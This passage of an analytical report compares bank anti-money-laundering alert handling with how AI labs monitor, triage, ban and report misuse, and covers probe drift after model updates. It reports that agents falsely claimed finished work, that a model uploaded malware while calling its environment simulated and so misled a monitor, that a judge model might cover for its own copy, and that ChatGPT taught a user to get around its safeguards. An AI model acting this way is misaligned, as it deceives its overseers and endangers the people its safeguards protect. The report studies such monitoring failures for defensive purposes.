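FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million, and OCC (2018) announced one of $75 million. In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations during his tenure. Few people who set alert thresholds at AI labs face a comparable personal risk.

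### The backlog at Block

New York's financial regulator, NYDFS (2025), found serious deficiencies in monitoring between 2018 and 2021 at Block, the company that runs the payment service Cash App. According to BankersOnline, the number of alerts waiting for review grew from 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, partly because Block failed to predict how many alerts Cash App's new customers would generate. The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that Block filed some suspicious activity reports more than a year after the alert.

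Such delays follow from simple arithmetic:

growth of the backlog per day = new alerts per day − alerts reviewed per day

If the two figures for Block are two years apart, alerts arrived about 200 a day faster than staff closed them, a shortfall that might look tolerable in any one week. A team that cleared a hypothetical 400 a day would need almost 14 months to work through 169,000 alerts, even if no new ones arrived.

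Block paid a $40 million penalty. PYMNTS's *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App’s Anti-Money Laundering Failures* quotes Adrienne Harris, the head of the regulator, as saying that compliance "must keep pace with company growth". At a fixed threshold, doubling the traffic roughly doubles the alerts, so a lab can use its sales forecast to estimate its review work. Block's backlog was less damaging than U.S. Bank's suppression of alerts in one respect, because backlogged alerts can be counted and eventually read, whereas U.S. Bank had to reconstruct its suppressed alerts years later.

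### Should risk or staffing set the threshold?

Both cases suggest that a firm should decide how much risk justifies a review, set the alert threshold at that level, and then hire or automate until it can handle the alerts. If it can't, it should record the shortfall.

The invented lab can apply the rule by calculating the cost of finding each additional harmful exchange. If 15 minutes of an analyst's time costs $25, reading the 581 alerts that survive the second monitor costs about $14,500 a day, or $180 for each of the 81 harmful exchanges. Reading the 49,509 alerts that the second monitor discards would cost about $1.2 million a day and find nine more harmful exchanges, at nearly $140,000 each. Spending that much would be a waste for spam but might be worthwhile for help with a pathogen. Under the rule, the decision depends on the harm, not on how many analysts the lab employs.

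Banks object that they have a limited number of reviewers, and that too many alerts hide crime as effectively as a cap on alerts does. The Wolfsberg Group complains that banks feel obliged to tune their systems to still catch every case they have ever reported, which produces too many alerts. It adds that this can lead to more reports than the authorities can analyse.

The objection holds when people review alerts in order of arrival. Suppose a team can review 500 alerts a day. At a strict threshold, the monitor raises 500 alerts, of which 80 are harmful, and the team reviews them all. At a looser threshold, it raises 2,000, of which 95 are harmful. The team can now review only a quarter of the alerts, so it finds about 24 harmful ones, 56 fewer than at the strict threshold.

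But if the team sorts the 2,000 alerts by score and reads the top 500, it still finds the same 80 harmful ones. It also knows that 1,500 alerts went unread, and can read a few of those at random to estimate that about 1% of them are harmful. So limited staff justifies ranking alerts but not deleting them. U.S. Bank's staff was limited only because the bank chose not to hire more people. The alerts it discarded were often worth reading, since about half of those it sampled led to a report.

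A useful record of the shortfall gives the number of alerts above the risk threshold that nobody read, an estimate of how many were harmful, the name of the manager who accepted the shortfall, and the date that acceptance ends. The estimate should not come only from alerts that narrowly missed being reviewed. The Wolfsberg Group notes that banks usually test by lowering a threshold slightly, for example by 10%, and that this rarely reveals much. It suggests trying entirely different detection models on the same traffic.

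A firm that can't hire reviewers quickly can instead slow whatever produces the alerts. In spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments, the practice tasks on which its models learn by trial and error, faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide on each one that its monitors flagged. In April it imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use while staff rebuilt the review process. A payment company could do something similar by pausing new sign-ups, though it would lose business.

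### How many alerts reach people at AI labs

The labs' published figures on review cover text monitors that watch AI agents used by the labs' own staff. In these figures, the monitors screen a very large amount of activity, and only a very small number of cases reach human reviewers.

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each agent's whole session, including its reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity.

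OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every session that employees had separately reported. This comparison can reveal misses, but only of misbehaviour that somebody noticed. The company acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a longer chain of filters. A monitor that reads both prompts and answers flags about 1% of the internal traffic it checks. Another stage filters out 95% of those flags, and a summarising tool then picks out the most concerning of the rest. Researchers read about 50 sequences of actions each week, which come from this process and from the flags of another monitor that reads only the model's side.

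OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months come to about 46 a week, so people at OpenAI and Anthropic see almost the same number. This could be a coincidence, because OpenAI counts alerts above a level of severity while Anthropic counts what its researchers read. But Anthropic's figure was still about 50 in August, according to rud.is, and we would expect a steady number if reviewers' time set the limit. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 50. If it is a fixed limit, more serious incidents would go unread in a month with three times as many, as at U.S. Bank. The important differences from U.S. Bank are that Anthropic tries to select the worst cases and has published the number.

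### Which alerts to read first

The simplest way to rank alerts is by score. A better way is by expected harm, the probability that the alert is correct multiplied by the damage if it is. With invented numbers:

| Alert | Probability it is correct | Harm | Expected harm | Minutes to review | Expected harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a pathogen | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 17 |
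| Password-stealing software | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 15 | 20 |
| Bulk spam | 90% | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |

A team would start with the spam if it ranked alerts by score, and with the pathogen if it ranked them by expected harm. When time is short, it is better to rank by expected harm per minute of review. Here that puts the password-stealing software slightly ahead, because an analyst can settle four such alerts in the time one pathogen alert takes. Analysts may still be right to review an alert out of order if the harm will happen within hours.

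This ranking needs real probabilities, and a probe's score usually isn't one. Developers often train probes on data that is half harmful, where a well-calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that an exchange is harmful. Multiplying these odds by the odds of harm in live traffic gives the odds for a live exchange. If one live exchange in a million is harmful, a score of 0.95 means a chance of about 19 in a million, or one in 53,000. The correction doesn't change the order of alerts from a single probe, but it matters when a lab compares probes for different harms, whose base rates may differ a thousandfold.

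Under a strict ranking, nobody ever reads the spam alerts, so the lab learns nothing about them, including whether some are more serious than they look. It can avoid this by reserving a small share of each day's reviews for alerts drawn at random from every category.

Grouping alerts into cases saves more time. If one account sets off 40 alerts in a day, an analyst who reads them together may need half an hour instead of ten hours. She may also see a pattern that isn't visible in any single exchange. rud.is reports that Anthropic has caught several attacks made through compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests over time.

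U.S. Bank used a crude version of this. If an account had raised an alert in the past 90 days, the bank's scenarios would not raise another, however suspicious the new activity was and whether or not the earlier alert had led to a report. A limited review of three scenarios in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that FinCEN calls "productive". A sound grouping rule adds each new alert to the existing case and reopens the case if an analyst has already closed it.

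The lab also has to decide which analyst reviews which alerts. Suppose there are 100 alerts about fake accounts and 100 about stolen cards, all of them real fraud, and two analysts who can each review 100. Ana recognises 90% of the fake accounts and 85% of the stolen cards, while Ben recognises 80% and 50%. If Ana takes the stolen cards and Ben the fake accounts, they catch 165 frauds. If Ana instead takes the fake accounts, where she does best, they catch 140.

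Researchers study this problem as "learning to defer", in which a system decides whether to settle a case itself or pass it to a particular person. FiFAR, a public dataset from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, pairs bank account applications with the decisions of 50 simulated analysts who differ in skill and bias, and limits how many cases each can take. Researchers can use it to compare ways of assigning alerts under a realistic workload. Because the analysts' errors are simulated, a method that does well on FiFAR still needs testing on people, who also get tired and learn.

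### Checking the alerts that reviewers dismiss

Analysts make mistakes too, and low precision encourages them to dismiss alerts they should investigate. An analyst who dismissed all 581 of the invented lab's daily alerts without reading them would be right 86% of the time, and if she did the same with all 50,090 alerts from the first monitor, she would be right 99.8% of the time. A manager who judged her by her share of correct decisions would rate her highly even though she had missed every true alert.

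Anthropic uses monitors to flag training environments that may be flawed, since a flawed environment can reward a model for cheating. Reviewers then decide whether each flag is valid. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that reviewers had in some cases dismissed valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Its description of the monitors does not mention activations.

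Anthropic doesn't say how many wrong dismissals there were or what caused them. Overload is a plausible cause, since flawed environments were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. At least some of the flags identified real problems. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

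The usual remedy is to have a second analyst reread a random sample of dismissed alerts without knowing the earlier decision. Suppose the lab's analysts recognise 71 of the 81 harmful alerts and dismiss the other 510 alerts, including the ten harmful ones they missed. A sample of 50 dismissals a day would then contain about one mistake, or about 30 in a month, which is enough to estimate the error rate and see which kinds of alert analysts wrongly dismiss.

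Checkers should be independent of the people whose work they check. At U.S. Bank, the employee who managed the monitoring software also prepared its "validations", even after the OCC had objected in 2010 that an earlier validator was not independent.

### Letting language models close alerts

In the invented lab, the second monitor closes 49,509 alerts a day, and nobody looks at them again. This gives it more influence than all the analysts together. In practice, this second stage is often a language model, so the lab has to know whether it can trust one to close alerts.

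The best argument for using AI to review alerts is that nothing else can handle the volume. After its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed about 1,500 working years to review them at 15 minutes each. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but four known incidents are a small test, and an earlier automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a group that contained one of the four.

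Anthropic has also tested part of its regular pipeline by inserting five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic. The second stage passed four of them on to people. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. In real use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the pipeline didn't pass either one on. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of misconduct.

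A language model used as a monitor can also be misled by what it reads. Anthropic ran new monitors that read a model's reasoning on the cybersecurity incidents, and they missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, and the new monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on.

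*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a similar weakness in a different task, in which language models read transcripts of AI agents at work and had to spot false claims to have finished a job. An agent might say it has refunded a customer, for example, when the database shows that it hasn't. In simulated customer-service work, none of the models exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, even with the full specification of the task. They tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success.

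A simple classifier based on which words and phrases appear scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. At the same number of flags, such detectors found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best judge. The comparison somewhat favours the detectors, because Advani trained them on labelled examples from the same benchmark and gave the judges none. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old models, and the detectors looked for false claims of success rather than misuse. Still, a lab that plans to use a language model to close alerts should first check that the model beats a simple classifier trained on the lab's own reviewed cases.

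A judge might also cover for the agent if both are copies of the same model. Anthropic saw no sign of this in several small tests, though the scenarios were artificial and another Claude model did most of the grading.

These results support giving language models more freedom to escalate alerts than to close them. A wrong escalation wastes 15 minutes, but the analyst who reads it can correct it, whereas a wrong closure may never be discovered. A lab could let a model close alerts on its own where the possible harm is small, and elsewhere use it to summarise the evidence and rank the queue. The lab could also hide the agent's reasoning from one of its judges, so that the agent's account of its own behaviour can't sway all of them.

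Random sampling works well for checking analysts' dismissals but poorly for checking automated closures. Of the invented lab's 49,509 closed alerts, nine are harmful. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would have to reread about 14,000 closed alerts, roughly 24 times as many as they review in a day. Planting harmful transcripts is far more efficient. If the lab inserts 59 and the model passes every one on instead of closing it, the lab can be 95% confident that the model passes on at least 95% of cases like those.

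The result holds only for cases that resemble the planted ones, and only until someone changes the filter. Anthropic says it regularly updates the filters in its second stage without measuring how the changes affect what they catch. Rerunning the test on a saved set of planted transcripts after each update would take little human effort, since the reviewer in that test is a machine.

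## What follows a confirmed alert: blocks, bans and reports

Once a monitor or an analyst confirms an alert, an AI lab can block one reply, restrict the account, ban it, or tell the authorities. A bank can likewise refuse a payment, limit an account, close it, or file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

### How much evidence each response needs

The formula for blocking a request also works for the harsher responses. The firm should act when the probability that the person is dangerous exceeds c / (c + h), where c is the cost of acting against an innocent person and h is the harm that acting prevents if the person is guilty. For each step up, h counts only the harm that the milder steps would not have prevented. With invented numbers:

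| Response | Cost if innocent (c) | Extra harm prevented if guilty (h) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one reply | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Restrict the account | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Ban the account | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Tell the police | 400 | 100 | 80% |

A mistaken block does little harm because the user can rephrase the question, so a monitor can make that decision alone, within seconds, from a single exchange. A restriction should be based on a pattern across several exchanges. A ban can cut people off from a tool they need for work, so somebody should read the conversations first. Staff must base any case against a person on the text, not on a probe's score, and before calling the police they also need evidence about the person's identity and intentions, which a probe can't supply.

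These thresholds change with the stakes. If telling the police might prevent a murder, so that h is 3,600 instead of 100, the threshold for telling them falls from 80% to 10%. The harm a mistake does also depends on how the recipient responds. A SAR goes into a confidential database and usually leads to no contact with the customer, so the law can require one on mere suspicion, but a lab's call to the police may send officers to someone's home.

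### What US law requires of banks

The government's online code of regulations sets out the duty in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. It covers completed or attempted transactions that involve at least $5,000, singly or together. The bank must report them if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to disguise criminal money.
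- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The café owner's four deposits of about $9,000 would qualify if the bank suspected her of avoiding the report on cash above $10,000. "Reason to suspect" also covers a bank that had the facts but failed to become suspicious. Banks may report smaller sums voluntarily.

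The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after first detecting facts that may justify one, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. In urgent cases, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

The law protects the bank and its staff from liability to anyone for making the report or for not telling the customer about it. Willkie's *Safe Harbor Provision* notes that some courts apply this protection only to reports made in good faith.

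Nobody at the bank may disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists. Even if the bank receives a subpoena for a report, it has to refuse and notify FinCEN.

Banks and others had asked regulators how much this secrecy lets a bank tell its customers. FinCEN and four other agencies answered in September 2026 with the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). Under the statement, a bank may tell a customer that it is closing her account over suspected fraud, discuss the dates and amounts of the payments, and ask where the money came from, even if a knowledgeable customer could guess that a report exists.

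The statement did not change the law. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), published in late October, lists no change to the reporting rule either, although regulators had proposed new rules for banks' wider compliance programmes.

Little of this has an equivalent for an AI lab that suspects a user of planning violence or misuse:

| | US bank | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reason to suspect | The lab's own policy |
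| Minimum size | $5,000 | None |
| Deadline | 30 or 60 days | None |
| Recipient | FinCEN | Whomever the lab chooses |
| Legal protection for reporting | Broad | No general equivalent |
| Telling the person | Forbidden | Up to the lab |

A lab could adopt a written standard and a deadline without waiting for a law, but it can't grant itself immunity from lawsuits. A lab that bans people would also find it harder to keep its suspicions secret. A bank can report a customer and leave the account open, so that investigators can follow the money without alerting her. A lab's ban alerts the user, who may open another account that the lab doesn't recognise.

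### Why heavy fines can make reports useless

In a model published in 2011, Takáts works out when fines for missed reports backfire. The working-paper version, *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), assumes that a bank can never be sure whether a payment is laundering, and that a report can't convey how strongly the bank suspects a payment. In the model, the authorities fine the bank if they prosecute a payment it didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent one.

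Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 payments are laundering and that the bank's checks classify 90% of payments correctly:

| | Looks suspicious | Looks clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The bank would ideally report only the 1,080 suspicious payments. But 10 of the 8,920 clean-looking payments, or 0.11%, are laundering too, and each could lead to a fine. Let β be that share, I the probability that the authorities investigate an unreported payment, F the fine, and c the cost of filing a report. The bank will report even clean-looking payments when:

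β × I × F > c

If a report costs $50 and the authorities investigate 1% of unreported payments, this happens once the fine exceeds about $4.5 million. Fines can also be too low. If monitoring costs $1 per payment, a bank facing a fine below about $71,000 would save money by not monitoring. If the fine is between those two amounts, the bank monitors payments and reports only the suspicious-looking ones.

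In the model, the authorities investigate each group of payments in proportion to the chance that a payment in it is laundering. With selective reports, they might investigate 803 of the 1,080 reported payments and 89 of the rest, and catch 67 of the 100 cases of laundering. If the bank reports all 10,000 payments, the reports no longer help the authorities choose which ones to investigate, so they pick the same number, 892, at random and catch about nine cases.

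In this extreme case society would be better off with no fines, because the bank pays for monitoring and reporting that give the authorities no information. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will then investigate more. Unreported payments are then more likely to be discovered, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive to report. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

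### How well the model fits

The American figures that Takáts collected fit his prediction. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, so the pattern doesn't prove that the extra reports caused the decline.

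Filings have since multiplied. Takáts's chart shows fewer than 700,000 from all types of firm in 2004. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 4.7 million for fiscal 2024, or 12,870 a day. Counts for 2025 differ. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, up 8%, while OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives 4.8 million for the fiscal year. The growth alone can't confirm the model, since fraud could have increased too. The model's central claim is that the additional reports make the whole collection less informative.

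Two studies of Italy come closer to testing that claim, and they disagree. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) covers 2009 to 2012, after Italy began asking banks to use more judgement. It concludes that banks probably reported more innocent customers but missed fewer launderers, though it infers the drop in misses from a theoretical model.

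The model's assumptions also exaggerate the damage from bad reports, which waste investigators' time but don't make the good reports worthless. A real SAR describes what happened, and investigators can search millions of reports for a name. According to the IRS, teams in all 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to pick out the useful reports, and seized $385.4 million in assets between fiscal 2023 and 2025.

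Regulators also tend to punish banks for broken monitoring systems, as they did with TD Bank and U.S. Bank, rather than for missing a single suspicious payment. Their 2026 proposals would go further. Morrison Foerster says the proposals would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, which should give banks less reason to file reports defensively.

So reports from American and Italian banks do carry some information, unlike in the extreme case. But the underlying incentive is real, and AI labs are beginning to face it because of a case in Canada.

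### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system had flagged the account, though O'Leary doesn't say whether it read text or activations. Staff then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not see "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned* quotes the company's threshold at the time as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

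ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the suspect's conversations described violent scenarios and that employees discussed going to the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it.

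Canada's federal police, the RCMP, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says OpenAI met its officials the day after the attack, in a previously planned meeting, and didn't mention its concerns about the account.

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI had loosened its criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can refer the case to the police, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It also promised to get better at recognising people who return after a ban, because the attacker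 had used a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

OpenAI had started revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the attack. The letter doesn't mention a look-back review, in which staff would have applied the new criteria to accounts they had decided not to report. Such a review might have brought the June case back to their attention in time to call the police.

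In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The same month, the American journalist Mark Follman published some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that they showed ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. If so, the mildest response, refusing a single reply, had also failed. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general asked the federal government to amend criminal law to ensure accountability for AI.

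### When should a lab call the police?

One argument for a lower threshold is that a lab sees only part of the evidence. Its staff see a conversation, while the police may also know about earlier threats, weapons or calls from the family. Banks can likewise report on suspicion because somebody else will combine their report with other evidence. Few people are likely to give a chatbot a complete plan for an attack, so a lab that waits for one will miss most attackers. When lives are at stake, the formula also justifies acting at a fairly low probability.

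The argument for a higher threshold starts with the many people who say violent things but never hurt anyone, including novelists, teenagers showing off, and people frightened by their own thoughts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of a lab's 100 million users are planning an attack. With a higher threshold, the lab reports three of them and 100 harmless users. With a lower one, it reports eight of them and 4,000 harmless users. The lower threshold therefore adds 780 reports about harmless users for each additional attacker reported.

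Those reports reveal private conversations, and some would lead to police visits. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, and then it can't tell them where to get help. Police who receive 4,000 reports may give each one less attention, as Takáts would predict.

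Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after a lab sends a report. If every report sends armed officers to someone's home, 780 reports for each extra attacker is hard to accept. It would be much easier to accept if a specialist team first checked names against police records and closed most cases without contacting anyone. FinCEN receives banks' reports on behalf of law enforcement, but AI labs have no such intermediary.

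The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't show where the threshold should be. In hindsight the account obviously deserved a report, but judging the policy requires knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without calling the police, and what their owners did afterwards. Missed reports are also more likely to lead to lawsuits than needless ones, because the families of people killed after a missed report have an obvious reason to sue, while someone who gets a needless police visit suffers a smaller, less visible harm. A lab that worries mainly about lawsuits will therefore report too much, like the bank in Takáts's model.

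### Where labs already have to report

Child sexual abuse material is the established exception to labs' freedom to decide. US law requires online providers that learn of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse, though it doesn't require them to search for it. Anthropic (2026) submitted 15,079 reports in the first half of the year:

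| How Anthropic found the case | Reports |
|---|---|
| Match with a known image or video | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |

These categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. The matches, about 84% of all reports, come from hashing, which turns an uploaded file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse material. Hashing doesn't use the model's activations.

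A reporting duty works comparatively well here because the material itself is illegal. Reviewers rarely have to guess what the user intended, and a match with a known file is strong evidence. A violent conversation, however, may be legal, and an attacker or a novelist could write the same words. A duty to report "dangerous" conversations would leave labs to define "dangerous", and they would have an incentive to define it broadly.

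### Wrongful closures, bans and blocks

A bank customer can't contest a report that she isn't allowed to know about. Takáts mentions that a bank once falsely reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering. A report alone may not harm a customer, but losing her account can. If the bank closed the café owner's account, she might be unable to pay her staff or suppliers. Under the September statement, the bank can tell her which deposits raised concern, which gives her a chance to produce her catering invoices. But the statement doesn't require the bank to tell her or to reconsider.

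AI labs can offer appeals more easily because they have no secret report to protect. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of those appealed and 0.4% of all bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were mistaken at the same rate as those that were appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken in total. The true number is probably much lower, because somebody who runs hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban. The 11.4 million bans also include some for reasons unrelated to dangerous requests, such as living in a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

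Appeals need staff too. Anthropic received about 2,200 a day, and reviewing them at 15 minutes per appeal would occupy 79 people. But successful appeals also give a lab corrected labels for retraining its monitors. Users need to know what they supposedly did wrong to appeal effectively, but an explanation that is too precise also teaches offenders what to avoid. A sensible compromise is to name the rule and the conversation but not the feature that triggered the alert.

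Claude Fable 5's wide safety margin blocked security researchers, and an appeal is too slow for a tester who needs an answer the same day. Verified access addresses this by checking who users are before they send requests. Suppose that 5% of all users who ask for help breaking into a network are criminals, but only 0.1% of those who have proved their identity and employment are. A lab that blocks requests when the chance of a criminal user is above 1% should refuse unverified users and help verified ones, even when their requests are identical and get the same monitor score.

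Verification favours people with an employer who can vouch for them, so it may shut out students and independent researchers, who also find security flaws. Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves, so while a lab should relax blocking for verified users, it should keep logging their requests and reviewing alerts about them. If requests for ransomware suddenly come from a tester's account, the lab can restrict the account and phone the tester's employer before deciding on a ban.

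## How monitors lose accuracy over time

A monitor that passes every test at launch can be inaccurate a year later. This loss of accuracy is called drift. A probe scores a text as w·φ(text) + b, where φ is the model that turns the text into activations. The score becomes less reliable if people start sending different texts, if the lab changes which texts it counts as harmful, or if the lab replaces φ with a new version of the model.

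### What changes around a monitor

Traffic changes when people's habits change. The café owner's cash deposits look normal while most cafés take cash. If customers everywhere start paying by phone, the same deposits become unusual, but a threshold based on the old data won't flag them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues list customers' changing habits, along with fraudsters' changing strategies, among the main difficulties of detecting card fraud. An AI lab has the same problem when users who used to type short questions begin pasting in whole codebases. Some offenders also change their behaviour to avoid detection, but a monitor would lose accuracy even if nobody tried to evade it.

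What counts as harmful can change while the traffic stays the same. When a government imposes sanctions on a country, a routine payment to a supplier there may become illegal. When Anthropic narrowed its biology rules for Claude Fable 5, some questions that its classifier had correctly blocked became ones it should allow. Meta has changed which hazards its text monitor, Llama Guard, detects from one release to the next. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) leaves Llama Guard out of its main comparisons for this reason.

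Finally, the system a monitor measures can change. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, reports that a few banks mishandled critical data while changing their core systems, which could leave long gaps in monitoring. Once a bank reconnects the data, its rules work as before, but a probe may misread a new model's activations even when it receives all of them.

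### Testing frozen probes on updated models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), Evan Duan measured how much routine model updates damage monitors. He trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and ran the unchanged probes on them. The probes covered four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a model should refuse a request that sounds dangerous.

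Duan used twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven involved fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. Six of these used LoRA, a lightweight method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan then merged the matrices into the weights in three of the six. The seventh used QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

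He tested every combination at six layers, with five versions of each probe. That would have made 2,880 test cells, but three kinds of quantized Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520. He counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and a probe whose AUROC ended below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
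| Quantization (all five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and in these tests it mostly kept the activations similar too, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs. Merging made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new training, not from how the model was served.

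Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. One possible reason is that two of the seven fine-tuned versions had learned to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations those probes read. But some of the fine-tuning also retrained the models' refusals, and the refusal probes were barely affected. A lab therefore can't predict which probes an update will damage from the update's purpose alone.

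The updated models usually still contained the information that the old probes had detected. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes had lost accuracy because they relied on a direction that the model no longer used in quite the same way.

That suggested a repair called realignment, which needs no labels. The lab runs the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models and saves both sets of activations. It then fits a matrix A that turns each new activation x into an approximation of the old one, and runs the old probe on A·x. Duan tried this on a separate set of 216 cells. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. As a check, he tried random matrices and matrices fitted to mismatched prompts, and both made the probes worse.

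A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and recovered to 0.71 would pass. Most actual results were better. Realigned probes for personal information reached about 0.86, the same as before the updates.

Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using facts known beforehand, such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. A lab that could retest only 30% of its probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large accuracy drops by following this predictor's ranking than by using simpler selection methods. The advantage nearly disappeared on a language model absent from the predictor's training data, so the predictor would help a lab less with a new model family than with another update to a familiar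 one.

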